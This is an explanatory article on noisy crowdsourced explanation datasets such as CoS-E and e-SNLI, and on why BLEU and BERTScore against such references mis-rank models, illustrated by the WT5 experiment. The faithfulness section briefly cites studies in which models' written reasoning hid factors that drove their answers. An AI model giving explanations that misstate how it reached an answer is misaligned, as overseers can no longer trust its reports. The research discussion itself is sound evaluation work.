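# Noisy crowdsourced explanation datasets and the risk of evaluating models on them

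## What explanation datasets are and how they are used to score models

An explanation dataset is a collection of questions or other small tasks for a language model, each with its correct answer and a human's explanation of why that answer is correct. Researchers who want models to give reasons for their answers need human explanations as examples and for comparison with the models' reasons. Paid crowdworkers wrote most of these, usually a sentence at a time through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the quality of the explanations varies widely.

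In one example of a good explanation, the question is what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but had kept its general shape. The options are "punctured", "popular in america", "full of air", "gone" and "round", and the right answer is "full of air". The explanation is "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) cites it as an explanation that adds background knowledge without giving the answer away.

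The question belongs to *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with 12,247 questions written by crowdworkers. A worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three related ones, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the related concepts as its only correct answer. Each question also got two more wrong options, for a total of five. People got 88.9% right, and the best model of the time got 55.9%. The explanation comes from CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a later addition to the dataset introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019).

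In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" are labelled a contradiction. A crowdworker explained the label this way: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected such explanations for an existing set of about 570,000 sentence pairs.

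Both examples are free-text explanations, which say in a sentence or two of ordinary language why an item has its answer or label. Many papers call them rationales. The main alternative is a highlight, a set of words or sentences marked in the input. For the pair about the stick, an annotator might mark "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Highlights work less well for the basketball because the fact that matters (air escapes through holes) is not in the question.

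### What the explanations are for

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, names three uses for them. First, they can provide an extra training signal for the task itself. When Rajani and colleagues gave a classifier the CoS-E explanations alongside the questions during training, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA development questions rose from 63.8% to 65.5%. Second, they can be used to train models to explain. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict a label and write a reason for it, which is now called self-rationalization. Third, they can serve as a standard for judging the explanations that models generate. The human explanation is then called a reference explanation (papers often write "gold"), and a model's explanation scores highly if it resembles the reference. *Situated Natural Language Explanations* (2023), for instance,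 uses the CoS-E explanations for 1,000 questions as references to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and several other models.

Researchers notice when explanations are useless as a training signal because accuracy fails to rise, but when explanations are useless as references, the scoring program still returns a number that looks normal.

The review covers 65 datasets, but this is a count of table rows, so a dataset with both highlights and free text appears twice. Of the 27 free-text rows, 20 involve crowdworkers, who did all the collecting for 15 of them. Eighteen of the 27 have a single explanation per item.

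### How BLEU and BERTScore work

BLEU comes from machine translation. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed in *BLEU* to judge a translation by its closeness to human translations. They said this required a numerical measure of closeness and a body of "good quality human reference translations". People who use BLEU to score explanations tend to assume that their reference explanations are good.

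The calculation has four steps.

1. Split the candidate text into all its runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words.
2. For each length, work out what fraction of those runs also occur in the reference. A run counts only as often as the reference contains it. Otherwise a candidate consisting of "the" seven times over would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with the cap it scores 2/7.
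3. Take the geometric mean of the four fractions, that is, the fourth root of their product.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty, so that very short candidates cannot win by playing safe. The penalty is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. If the candidate has *c* words and the reference a larger number *r*, it is e^(1 − r/c).

Suppose the reference is the 12-word basketball explanation and a model writes the 10-word sentence "Air cannot stay in a ball that has a hole". Eight of the ten single words match, since "ball" is missing from the reference and "a" occurs there only once. Six of the nine two-word runs also match, as do four of the eight three-word runs and two of the seven four-word runs. The product of these four fractions is 0.076, and its fourth root is 0.525. Multiplying by the brevity penalty, e^(−0.2) or 0.819, gives a score of 0.43. Papers usually multiply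 by 100 and would report 43.

Two other candidates show how the measure behaves.

| Candidate | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Brevity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air cannot stay in a ball that has a hole. | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Air can stay in any object that has a hole in it. | 11/12 | 9/11 | 8/10 | 7/9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| The air would leak out through the puncture. | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.61 | 0 |

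The false sentence scores almost twice as much as the true one above it, and a good explanation in different words scores zero. Three sentences are not a fair test of BLEU, though. Papineni and colleagues add up the matches over a whole test corpus before dividing, and they warn that scores on single sentences often differ from human judgment. They expected differences of style to cancel out. They also allowed for several references per sentence, which raises scores: a human translator got 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. But a translator's source text fixes what the translation must convey, while someone explaining an answer chooses which fact to mention, and differences in that choice are much larger than differences in style.

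BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. It then computes the cosine similarity between every vector in the candidate and every vector in the reference; the value is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Recall, R, is the average similarity between each reference word and its most similar candidate word. Precision, P, is the average similarity between each candidate word and its most similar reference word. The usual final score is F = 2PR/(P + R). Users can give rare words more weight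 and, because raw scores fall in a narrow range, rescale the result against the average for randomly paired sentences.

"Imported" can now match "foreign", but the reference is still the only standard, so a candidate that resembles a nonsensical reference scores well.

These scores agree only weakly with people's opinions of explanations, even when the references are decent. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, has human ratings for 3,566 generated explanations. BERTScore and METEOR, a relative of BLEU that accepts synonyms, came closest to those ratings, with a rank correlation of at most 0.293, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On one of the datasets, BLEU had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

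Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each test item, so they could use BLEU to score one human explanation against the other two. The human explanations scored 22.51 and their model's scored 22.40, so by BLEU the model explained about as well as people do. The researchers then graded the model's explanations for the first 100 test items by hand. Among the 80 items that the model had labelled correctly, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct. They concluded that BLEU was "not reliable" for the task and switched to human evaluation. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), other papers that evaluate on e-SNLI compare 50 to 100 randomly chosen reference explanations with the model's by hand.

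### Plausibility and faithfulness

Even with clean references and a metric that tracked human judgment perfectly, the score would only measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation justifies the answer to human readers. It would not measure faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two.

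The crowdworker who wrote about air and holes was explaining why "full of air" is correct and never saw the model, so the sentence contains no information about what the model did. Suppose the model picks "round" and then writes that air cannot stay in an object with a hole. It gets an excellent score for an explanation that supports an answer it did not give. An explanation that showed why it picked "round" would score worse. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to BLEU in general terms.

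Jacovi and Goldberg think human raters can't measure faithfulness any better than human references can. People who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Human references always support the correct prediction, but a test of faithfulness has to cover wrong predictions too. Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one could be harmful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a courtroom judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model arrived at it.

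Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the answer or the model's output. It is one way to get closer to evaluating the model itself, and it needs no reference text. Faithfulness itself remains difficult to measure. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had affected the answer, and others in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating faithfulness tests as an open problem because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

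Plausibility is still useful. A plausible explanation helps a reader who wants to know why a punctured ball is not full of air, regardless of what happened inside the model. But a score against human references can measure only plausibility, and only if the references are themselves plausible.

### Defects and legitimate variation

Annotation noise refers to any explanation that is wrong, off-topic, copied or empty. Distinguishing these types is useful because a method that detects one can miss another.

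Copied text is the crudest kind of noise. An annotator pastes the same sentence under item after item, or lifts a phrase from the question. Off-topic text may be original, but it doesn't address the question. CoS-E, for example, gives "health complications" as the reason for filling a printer with ink. A restatement turns the question and answer into a statement without adding a reason. Sun and colleagues quote an explanation that says only that people are what you wait alongside in a reception area. A false statement gives a reason that is wrong, either about the world (air stays in punctured objects) or about the item itself.

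It can be hard to fault an annotator for an explanation that only restates the hypothesis. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) quotes an e-SNLI pair in which the premise is that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The annotator's explanation is that the men are attending the festival. This is a poor explanation, but it is not clear what the annotator should have written instead. Tan argues that everyday explanations are always incomplete because nobody sets out every step from first principles, and on an easy item the omitted step may be the only one.

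An explanation leaks the label when it names the answer or is worded so that a reader can guess it without reasoning. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about where to get great coffee in a Spanish-speaking North American country. The explanation says that Mexico is a large coffee producer, and only one of the answer options is a country. This explanation leaks the answer but is still relevant and informative. Hase and colleagues deny that leakage makes an explanation bad, and they estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and about 97% in e-SNLI. Leakage is harmful in some uses, such as when a classifier receives the explanation as input and can get the answer directly from it.

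Legitimate variation, by contrast, is the difference between explanations that are all acceptable for the same item, and it is common. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI items, three per item, into eight types of reasoning, such as drawing on the meanings of words or on knowledge of social customs. For 613 of the items (61.2%), the annotators used more than one type to justify the same label. In one example, annotators gave different reasons why a sweatshirt conflicts with a tank top. One wrote that people do not usually wear the two together, and another that one does not wear a tank top in Alaska. Explanations were less similar to one another, by BLEU and other measures, when an item's explanations used more types of reasoning.

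A low score has at least three possible causes. The model's explanation may be bad, the reference may be bad, or both may be fine but make different points. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that a single reference can penalise a plausible explanation just for disagreeing with it. With one reference per item, the data can't show which cause applies. A program can catch some copied references, because the same sentence appears under unrelated questions, but someone has to read and judge the rest.

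Extra explanations help, but on their own they do not show whether three annotators differ because one was careless or because all three are right. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two cases in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items and explained every label, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. They did not endorse 221 of their own explanations. For example, one annotator had explained a label for a pair about Jesuits in Asia by saying that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand, and all four, including the writer, later rejected this explanation. The work took about 41 hours per annotator.

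Few datasets have had similar treatment. Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations per item for validation and testing but one per item for training. Rajani and colleagues collected one per item throughout CoS-E, so researchers cannot use it even to compare human explanations of the same item, the comparison that led Camburu and colleagues to give up on BLEU.

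## CoS-E: how a noisy dataset was collected and released

Rajani and three colleagues at Salesforce made CoS-E to test whether a model answers everyday questions better when it also has people's reasoning about them. They collected the thousands of explanations they needed from Mechanical Turk workers and used a few automatic checks to filter out the worst.

### The workers' task

*Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning in Neural Networks*, a Salesforce AI Research blog post about the project, includes the instructions given to workers. Each worker saw a CommonsenseQA question with its correct answer and the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Workers first highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, then used those words to write a brief explanation that could serve as the commonsense reasoning behind the question. For the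 punctured basketball, a worker might highlight "hole" and write that air escapes through holes.

The prompt gave workers no way to disagree with the answer. Talmor and colleagues had kept a question if at least one of two checkers answered it correctly, and people still get roughly one question in nine wrong. On those questions, workers probably had to defend an answer they would not have picked. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an explanation written by an unsure annotator is at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess. They recommend asking annotators whether they agree with the label, but list no such question among CoS-E's checks.

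The checks they do list are below. The first three ran in the worker's browser and the last one after collection.

| Check | What it stopped | What still got past it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker must highlight at least one word of the question | Skipping the highlighting | Any word at all, relevant or not |
| The explanation must have at least four words | "because it is" | Any four words, such as "rivers flow trough valleys" |
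| The explanation must not be just a piece of the question or of an answer option | Pasting part of the question | The same piece with a word added, or text pasted from anywhere else |
| The researchers removed explanations that followed a template | "(answer) is the only option that is correct" | The same empty claim in other words, such as "this word is the most relevant" |

The river sentence and the sentence about the most relevant word each appear hundreds of times in the later version of CoS-E.

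These automated checks counted words and compared strings, so they could not detect whether an explanation was true or relevant to the question. They also did not compare an explanation with the same worker's earlier ones, so a worker who found one sentence that passed could paste it under many questions. The researchers ran further checks after collection but did not say what they were. They either did not search for duplicates or did not enforce that check.

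CoS-E had one annotator per item, so no second worker could object to a bad explanation. For VCR, a dataset of questions about images, workers had to pass a qualifying exam with written answers that the researchers read, and the lead author reviewed work every 48 hours. Someone reviewing CoS-E that often would have noticed the explanations about rivers. Still, the problem is hard, and the Salesforce team was not unusually careless. *COPA-SSE* (2022), a later dataset of partly structured explanations, calls quality control in free-form crowdsourcing "notoriously difficult".

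### From three options to five

CoS-E has two versions because CommonsenseQA does. In version 1.0, each question has three options, all related concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Version 1.11 adds two wrong options, one from ConceptNet and one written by a worker. For example, one question asks where someone is if they cross a river and get their feet wet but keep their body dry. The answer is "valley", and the wrong options in version 1.0 are "waterfall" and "bridge". Version 1.11 adds "bank" and "island", so a full explanation has to rule out four wrong options instead of two.

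Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, report that the average length of CoS-E explanations fell from 12.7 tokens (roughly, words) in version 1.0 to 7.0 in version 1.11. They also measured how well T5, a language model they trained separately for each task, could answer the questions with and without the human explanations.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.11 |
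|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 3 | 5 |
| Explanations for training questions | 7,610 | 9,741 |
| Explanations for validation questions | 950 | 1,221 |
| Average explanation length, in tokens | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| T5 accuracy from the question | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| T5 accuracy from the human explanation without the question | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| T5 accuracy from both | 90.4% | 80.8% |

CoS-E has 8,560 explanations in version 1.0 and 10,962 in version 1.11. T5 always saw the answer options. Without the question, it did much worse on version 1.11 than on version 1.0, but the gap doesn't only reflect worse explanations, since guessing gets a third of version 1.0's three-option questions right and only a fifth of version 1.11's five-option ones.

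Wiegreffe and colleagues locate the noise in version 1.11 and say that version 1.0 "does not have these issues", so they report results on both. This complicates the dispute over CoS-E, because the best-known defects come from a later version than the one that gave its creators their best results. Version 1.0 seems to have had some noise too. In the repository that accompanies the data, Salesforce's *Commonsense Explanations (CoS-E) Dataset*, the team provides raw and processed files and notes that it used the raw ones, "even though noisy", for every experiment in its paper.

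That remark in brackets is easy to miss. The repository has a section on gender bias in the CommonsenseQA questions, with advice to keep the bias in mind, but it has no such advice about the noise. In June 2020 Salesforce added the three-option questions so that others could reproduce the paper's results. It archived the repository in June 2025, making it read-only.

People who get the data elsewhere may not even see the remark. The copy in the TensorFlow catalogue has 9,741 training and 1,221 validation examples, so it is version 1.11. The catalogue describes it in one sentence as data for training language models to generate explanations.

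### The pasted explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović counted repeated text in version 1.11. They found "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, as the explanation for 529 different questions. "Health complications" appears 134 times, and "this word is the most relevant" and its variants appear 522 times. Together, these make up 1,185 of the 10,962 explanations, or about 11% (our calculation).

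The true share of bad explanations must be higher, because the count covers only three strings. It leaves out nonsense that occurs once. For example, one question is about a girl who thinks nobody should kiss boys because they have something, and the answer is "cooties". The explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". *Cooties* is also the title of a horror comedy, so the worker probably searched for the answer and pasted part of the result. This text passes the browser checks because it is five words long and does not occur in the question. The count also leaves out fluent sentences that explain nothing, and Sun and colleagues later found that few CoS-E explanations add any knowledge to the question. The river sentence may suit one or two of its 529 questions, but that hardly changes the total.

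"Health complications" has only two words, although the browser was supposed to reject anything under four. Either the check did not run on every batch or a later step shortened the text.

Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single annotator probably wrote all 529 of the explanations about rivers, which make up nearly 5% of the dataset. In crowdwork, a few workers often produce much of the data. Talmor and colleagues report that ten of the 122 workers who wrote the CommonsenseQA questions produced more than 85% of them. Limiting how much each person could contribute would have contained the damage, as would sorting the file alphabetically and scrolling through it.

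### The creators' defence

Rajani and colleagues wrote that many explanations remained noisy after the checks but that the quality was sufficient for their purposes. They were using the explanations to train models, and they could point to gains in accuracy.

In the simplest experiment, a BERT classifier that saw the human explanations during training gained 1.7 points, or about 16 questions out of 950 on version 1.0. It could not see them during the test because their writers had known the answers. Salesforce AI Research admitted that it did not fully understand why explanations absent from the test should help, but guessed that they contain facts about the world that the network can still use later.

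The main experiment got round the restriction by generating explanations. The researchers called this method CAGE, for Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations. It works as follows.

1. Take GPT, an early OpenAI language model, and show it the training questions with their options but without the correct answers. Train it to write the human explanations.
2. Have it write an explanation for every question, including the ones reserved for the test. It needs no answer, so this is not cheating.
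3. Train a BERT classifier to choose an option after reading the question, the options and the generated explanation.
4. Test the classifier on new questions with their generated explanations.

CAGE raised accuracy on version 1.0 from 63.8% to 72.6%, a gain of about 84 questions out of 950. This gain would be unlikely if the human explanations were mostly junk, because GPT would have learned to write junk, and a classifier that read it would not have improved. A language model trained on thousands of sentences can learn what most of them have in common without copying the worst ones, so a dataset may be useful for training despite containing many bad examples.

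Independent support came from Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023). In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, they gave T5 the human explanations at test time, which is a fair way to find out whether the explanations contain anything useful. On version 1.11, T5's accuracy rose from 60.8% without explanations to 80.3% with them. The accuracy of BART, another language model, rose from 44.3% to 70.0%. The models first had to learn how to use the explanations, since a T5 trained without them and given them only at test time got 61.0%. Yao and colleagues conclude that CoS-E helps models even though people judge it to be poor.

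So the creators were right that the data contain a usable signal. Their other results make it less clear what the signal consists of.

### Results that complicate the defence

On version 1.11, CAGE did not improve accuracy. The classifier got 55.7% with generated explanations and 56.7% without any. The number of answer options also changed in this version, so the pasted text may not be the cause. GPT was not given the correct answer, so its explanations could support a wrong option, and with five options there were more wrong ones to support.

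The T5 experiments suggest that generation was the weak step. Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained T5 to write explanations without knowing the answer, then gave these to the T5 model that had learned to answer from questions and human explanations. Its accuracy was 12.1 points below that of the question-only model on version 1.0 and 12.8 points below on version 1.11. The loss is almost the same in both versions, so the pasted text can't be the main cause. The result is consistent with the gain from CAGE on version 1.0, because the CAGE classifier trained on generated explanations and could learn how much weight to give them. The T5 model relied too heavily on the generated explanations because it had trained on human ones, which nearly always support the correct answer.

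Training T5 to produce an explanation along with its answer also lowered its accuracy, from 69.2% to 64.8% on version 1.0 and from 61.8% to 55.6% on version 1.11. These drops are not clear evidence against CoS-E, because Yao and colleagues found that T5 also lost almost 6 points when trained this way on ECQA, a more carefully made set of explanations for the same questions. Producing explanations seems to interfere with a small model's ability to answer correctly, whether the examples are good or bad.

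Rajani and colleagues also tested the explanations on people. Readers who saw only a CoS-E explanation guessed the correct answer 52% of the time. The low score may partly reflect the instructions, which never asked workers to write explanations that made sense without the question. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a reasonable answer to why friends eat hamburgers together, but it is an odd sentence on its own. T5 scored much higher, getting 84.8% from the explanations in version 1.0 without seeing the questions. The two results are only loosely comparable because the samples and conditions differ. T5 had also been trained on 7,610 explanations with their answers, so it could have learned the annotators' habits, such as including the correct answer word for word, which happens in 58% of the explanations in version 1.0.

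Finally, the researchers tried deliberately misleading explanations, and accuracy dropped from 60% to 30%. This result supports the creators' case, since it shows that the content of the explanations matters and that the gains did not come merely from having more text. But it also shows that an explanation could lead the classifier to a wrong answer. The classifier was using the text to identify one of the options, and a sentence can do that without justifying the choice. For example, "The answer is full of air" would identify the option perfectly but be worthless as an explanation.

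### Good enough to train on, not to score against

The accuracy gains do not show that CoS-E can serve as a standard for judging explanations, because data used for scoring must meet different requirements from data used for training.

Accuracy measures only whether the model chose the correct option, so an explanation can raise it by naming the answer, by containing a word that tends to go with the answer, or by giving a good reason. A reference explanation has to give a good reason, because models are scored on how closely their explanations resemble it. Accuracy gains can therefore hide bad reference explanations. Yao and colleagues found that human explanations added 18.3 points to T5's accuracy on version 1.0 and 19.5 points on version 1.11. The gain was slightly larger on version 1.11, even though that version contains over a thousand pasted explanations, partly because its lower baseline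 left more room for improvement.

Bad examples also affect training and evaluation differently. In training, a sentence that appears under 529 unrelated questions gives no information about which option is correct, so a classifier can learn to ignore it. In evaluation, a scoring program treats every reference explanation as correct. Suppose the explanation for the basketball question were one of the 529. A model that wrote "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" would get a BLEU score of 0, and a model that wrote "rivers flow trough valleys" would get 1 because its output matches the reference exactly, including the misspelling.

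Bad references can distort the ranking of models when some have been trained on CoS-E, though they might lower all scores equally if none had. Researchers often train a model on CoS-E's training explanations and then score it on the validation ones, which come from the same collection and follow the same patterns. Such a model gets credit for being brief, for naming the answer, and sometimes for reproducing pasted text, while a model or person who writes better explanations does not. Yao and colleagues mention one such case, in which other researchers wrote new explanations for CoS-E questions by hand and found that these had a very low BLEU score against the originals.

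Salesforce AI Research observed that CAGE's simple sentences were sometimes more informative than the human explanations, because they gave clearer guidance or added context. This is a good result for a training set, but it makes the problem worse if the human explanations are also used as references, because every such improvement then lowers the model's score.

Rajani and colleagues claimed only that CoS-E's quality was sufficient for their own work. Yao and colleagues, who have since made the best case for its usefulness, do not claim that it is good enough for scoring models. They write that human explanations should not simply be treated as a gold standard, and they caution that a dataset that does well on their measure of helpfulness may still look poor to human readers.

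## WT5: when a careful human scores worse than the model

The low BLEU score that Yao and colleagues mention comes from a Google experiment reported in *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a language model to explain its answers, then answered and explained some of the same questions themselves. Against the CoS-E reference explanations, the model's explanations scored ten times as high on BLEU as the researchers' own.

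### How WT5 learned to explain

The model was T5, which Google had trained on a large collection of web pages. It treats every task as reading one text and writing another. To classify a film review, for example, it reads the review after the prefix "sentiment:" and writes the word "negative". Narang and colleagues could therefore add explanations without changing the model or the training procedure. They changed only the text:

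1. Put the word "explain" in front of the input, so that the prefix becomes "explain sentiment:".
2. Add the human explanation to the text the model has to write, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible".
3. If a training example has no explanation, leave out both additions and train on the answer alone.
4. At test time, put "explain" in front of every input.

WT5 is short for "Why, T5?". The model writes its answer before its explanation, so the explanation can depend on the answer but can't change it. CAGE wrote the explanation first.

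The researchers trained two sizes of model, Base with about 220 million parameters and 11B with about 11 billion. Two of their four datasets, e-SNLI and the five-option version of CoS-E, have free-text explanations. The other two, a set of film reviews and the MultiRC reading test, have highlights.

### How the researchers scored the explanations

The WT5 researchers scored free-text explanations with BLEU, but argued that human judgment was more reliable. Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 examples from each dataset. A worker saw the input, the answer and the explanation, and said whether the explanation supported the answer. Five workers rated each example, and an explanation counted as correct if at least three accepted it. The examples came in batches of ten with a check question whose answer the researchers knew. If a worker failed the check or skipped a question, the researchers threw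 out the batch and had it rated again.

WT5 also includes a human baseline. For CoS-E, the researchers answered and explained some validation questions by hand and computed BLEU for their explanations. For e-SNLI, they used the human score of 22.5 from Camburu and colleagues.

The table in *WT5?!* puts the human BLEU and the human rating in one row, labelled "Human", which is easy to misread because the two numbers describe different texts. The BLEU score belongs to the explanations that people wrote for comparison. The rating belongs to the dataset's references. The results are clearer with a row for each text:

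| Text | CoS-E: BLEU | CoS-E: accepted by raters | e-SNLI: BLEU | e-SNLI: accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations people wrote for comparison | 0.51 | not rated | 22.5 | not rated |
| The dataset's references | used as the standard | 16% | used as the standard | 78% |
| WT5-Base | 4.63 | not rated | 32.4 | not rated |
| WT5-11B | 5.17 | 30% | 33.7 | 90% |

The researchers' own CoS-E explanations matched the references badly, but nobody rated them, so the experiment provides no direct evidence that they are good. We can safely assume they are better than "health complications", but the experiment didn't test this.

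### What went wrong on CoS-E

Narang and colleagues were surprised by their score of 0.51. After looking at the explanations, they blamed the score largely on low-quality references. Their two examples are the explanation of "cooties" as a horror comedy and "health complications" for the printer. A third appears in a picture of their rating form, where the question is what flower arrangements look good on, the answer is "table", and the reference is "Table Components BootstrapVue". BootstrapVue is a toolkit for building web pages, so this too is probably a pasted search result.

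*WT5?!* does not count how many references were this bad. Sun and colleagues, who point out that it lacks a detailed study of the noise, later sorted all 1,221 validation explanations by hand. Only 141, or 11.5%, add any background knowledge to the question. This is close to the 16% that the raters accepted, although the raters and Sun's team were answering different questions.

The two sizes of WT5 provide further evidence that BLEU measures very little here. WT5-Base answered 59.4% of the CoS-E questions correctly and WT5-11B answered 82.7%, but the larger model's BLEU score was only 0.54 points higher. A model that picks a wrong answer then explains that answer, so the larger model's explanations should be much better on average.

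In the printer example, the question is "What do you fill with ink to print?" and the reference explanation is "health complications". A careful person might write "A printer needs ink to put words on paper." The table compares that sentence with two worse ones.

| Candidate | Single words found in the reference | Two-word runs found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A printer needs ink to put words on paper. | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
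| Ink can cause health complications. | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| health complications | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The sensible sentence has no three-word or four-word matches either, so all four fractions and its BLEU score are zero. Narang and colleagues used a smoothed BLEU, which replaces zeros with small numbers, but this would raise the score of any other sentence without a match in much the same way. The other two candidates are too short or match too little to get a meaningful score on their own, since the reference has no runs of three words. But their matches still count towards the score for the whole test set, while the sensible sentence adds nine words to the total and no matches.

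Better writing would not have raised the score, as "The printer transfers ink to the page" also scores zero. On an item like this, good and bad explanations get the same score unless the bad one is about health.

### How junk references shrink or reverse a gap

Simple algebra shows how much such items distort a comparison between two systems. The derivation is ours, and its numbers are illustrative, not measured from any dataset.

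Let *e* be the share of references that are junk. Let *g* be a system's average score on items with good references and *j* its average score on items with junk ones. Its expected score on the whole test set is

(1 − *e*)*g* + *ej*.

This is exact for any measure that averages over items, such as BERTScore. It is only approximate for BLEU, which pools its counts.

Call the two systems A and B. The expected gap between them is

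(1 − *e*)(*g*_A − *g*_B) + *e*(*j*_A − *j*_B).

Suppose first that both systems have the same average score on junk items, as two sensible explanations would on the printer item. Then *j*_A = *j*_B, the second term disappears, and the gap shrinks to (1 − *e*) times its true size. The better system still comes out ahead on average, but its lead is harder to detect. The number of items needed to detect a gap is proportional to the variance of the item scores divided by the square of the gap. If scores vary as much on junk items as on good ones, the test set must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*)². If both systems score exactly the same on every junk item, those items add almost no variance, and the test set must grow by a factor of only about 1/(1 − *e*), enough to replace the lost good items.

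| Junk share | Part of the gap that remains | Growth needed if junk adds no variance | Growth needed if junk varies like good items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 89% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 25% | 75% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 84% | 16% | 6.3 times | 39 times |

The first row corresponds to the three pasted strings in CoS-E and the last to the share of references that the raters of *WT5?!* rejected. The last row is too pessimistic for CoS-E, because a rejected reference may still share something with a good explanation, as when it restates the question and answer and so contains the right words. If all the rejected references were junk, the 1,221 validation questions would be worth between 31 and 195 clean ones.

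Now suppose that system B has learned to imitate junk references and system A has not. A might score 0.30 on good references and 0.02 on junk, while B scores 0.24 on good references and 0.20 on junk.

| Junk share | A, the better explainer | B, which imitates junk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| 10% | 0.272 | 0.236 |
| 25% | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 40% | 0.188 | 0.224 |
| 50% | 0.160 | 0.220 |

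The gap is 0.06 − 0.24*e*, so the systems tie at *e* = 0.25, and above that the worse explainer scores higher. In general, the ranking flips when *e* exceeds A's lead on good references divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead on junk ones. A bigger test set can't fix this and only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Wrong answers in ordinary test sets are a milder version of the same problem. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. Removing or correcting them did not change the ranking of models. The formula predicts little change at that level, since 3.3% neutral junk shrinks the gap by only 3.3%, but CoS-E has far more noise.

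The comparison in *WT5?!* looks like the second case. The researchers wrote their explanations from scratch, while WT5 had trained on thousands of CoS-E explanations and could pick up the workers' habits. Narang and colleagues themselves write that WT5-11B's higher scores probably do not mean better explanations, and that the model has learned "spurious characteristics" of the references. They do not report how often the model wrote one of the pasted sentences, so it is likely but unproven that it also imitated outright junk.

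Imitating the annotators' style would have a similar effect even in a dataset without junk, and the results on MultiRC suggest that this happens. WT5-11B scored 76.9 for overlap with the reference highlights and the researchers scored 51.8, but raters accepted 50% of the model's highlights and 51% of the references. The model was much better than a person at reproducing what annotators had marked, yet raters saw no improvement over the annotators' own work.

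### What e-SNLI adds

A person also scored lower than the trained model on e-SNLI, a fairly clean dataset where raters accepted 78% of the reference explanations. Junk explanations can't be the main reason for that gap, so some of the model's lead on CoS-E must also come from something else.

The size of the model's e-SNLI lead, 33.7 against 22.5, is uncertain because the two BLEU scores come from different papers. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, warns that such scores are not directly comparable. He found differences of up to 1.8 points between common settings, mainly because programs split the reference into words in different ways. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, scored WT5-11B's actual explanations and got 29.01. They also scored the design that Camburu and colleagues had used,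 which got 19.77 instead of its original 22.40. If the human score would have dropped by the same amount, the model's lead is still large, at about 9 points rather than 11 (our estimate).

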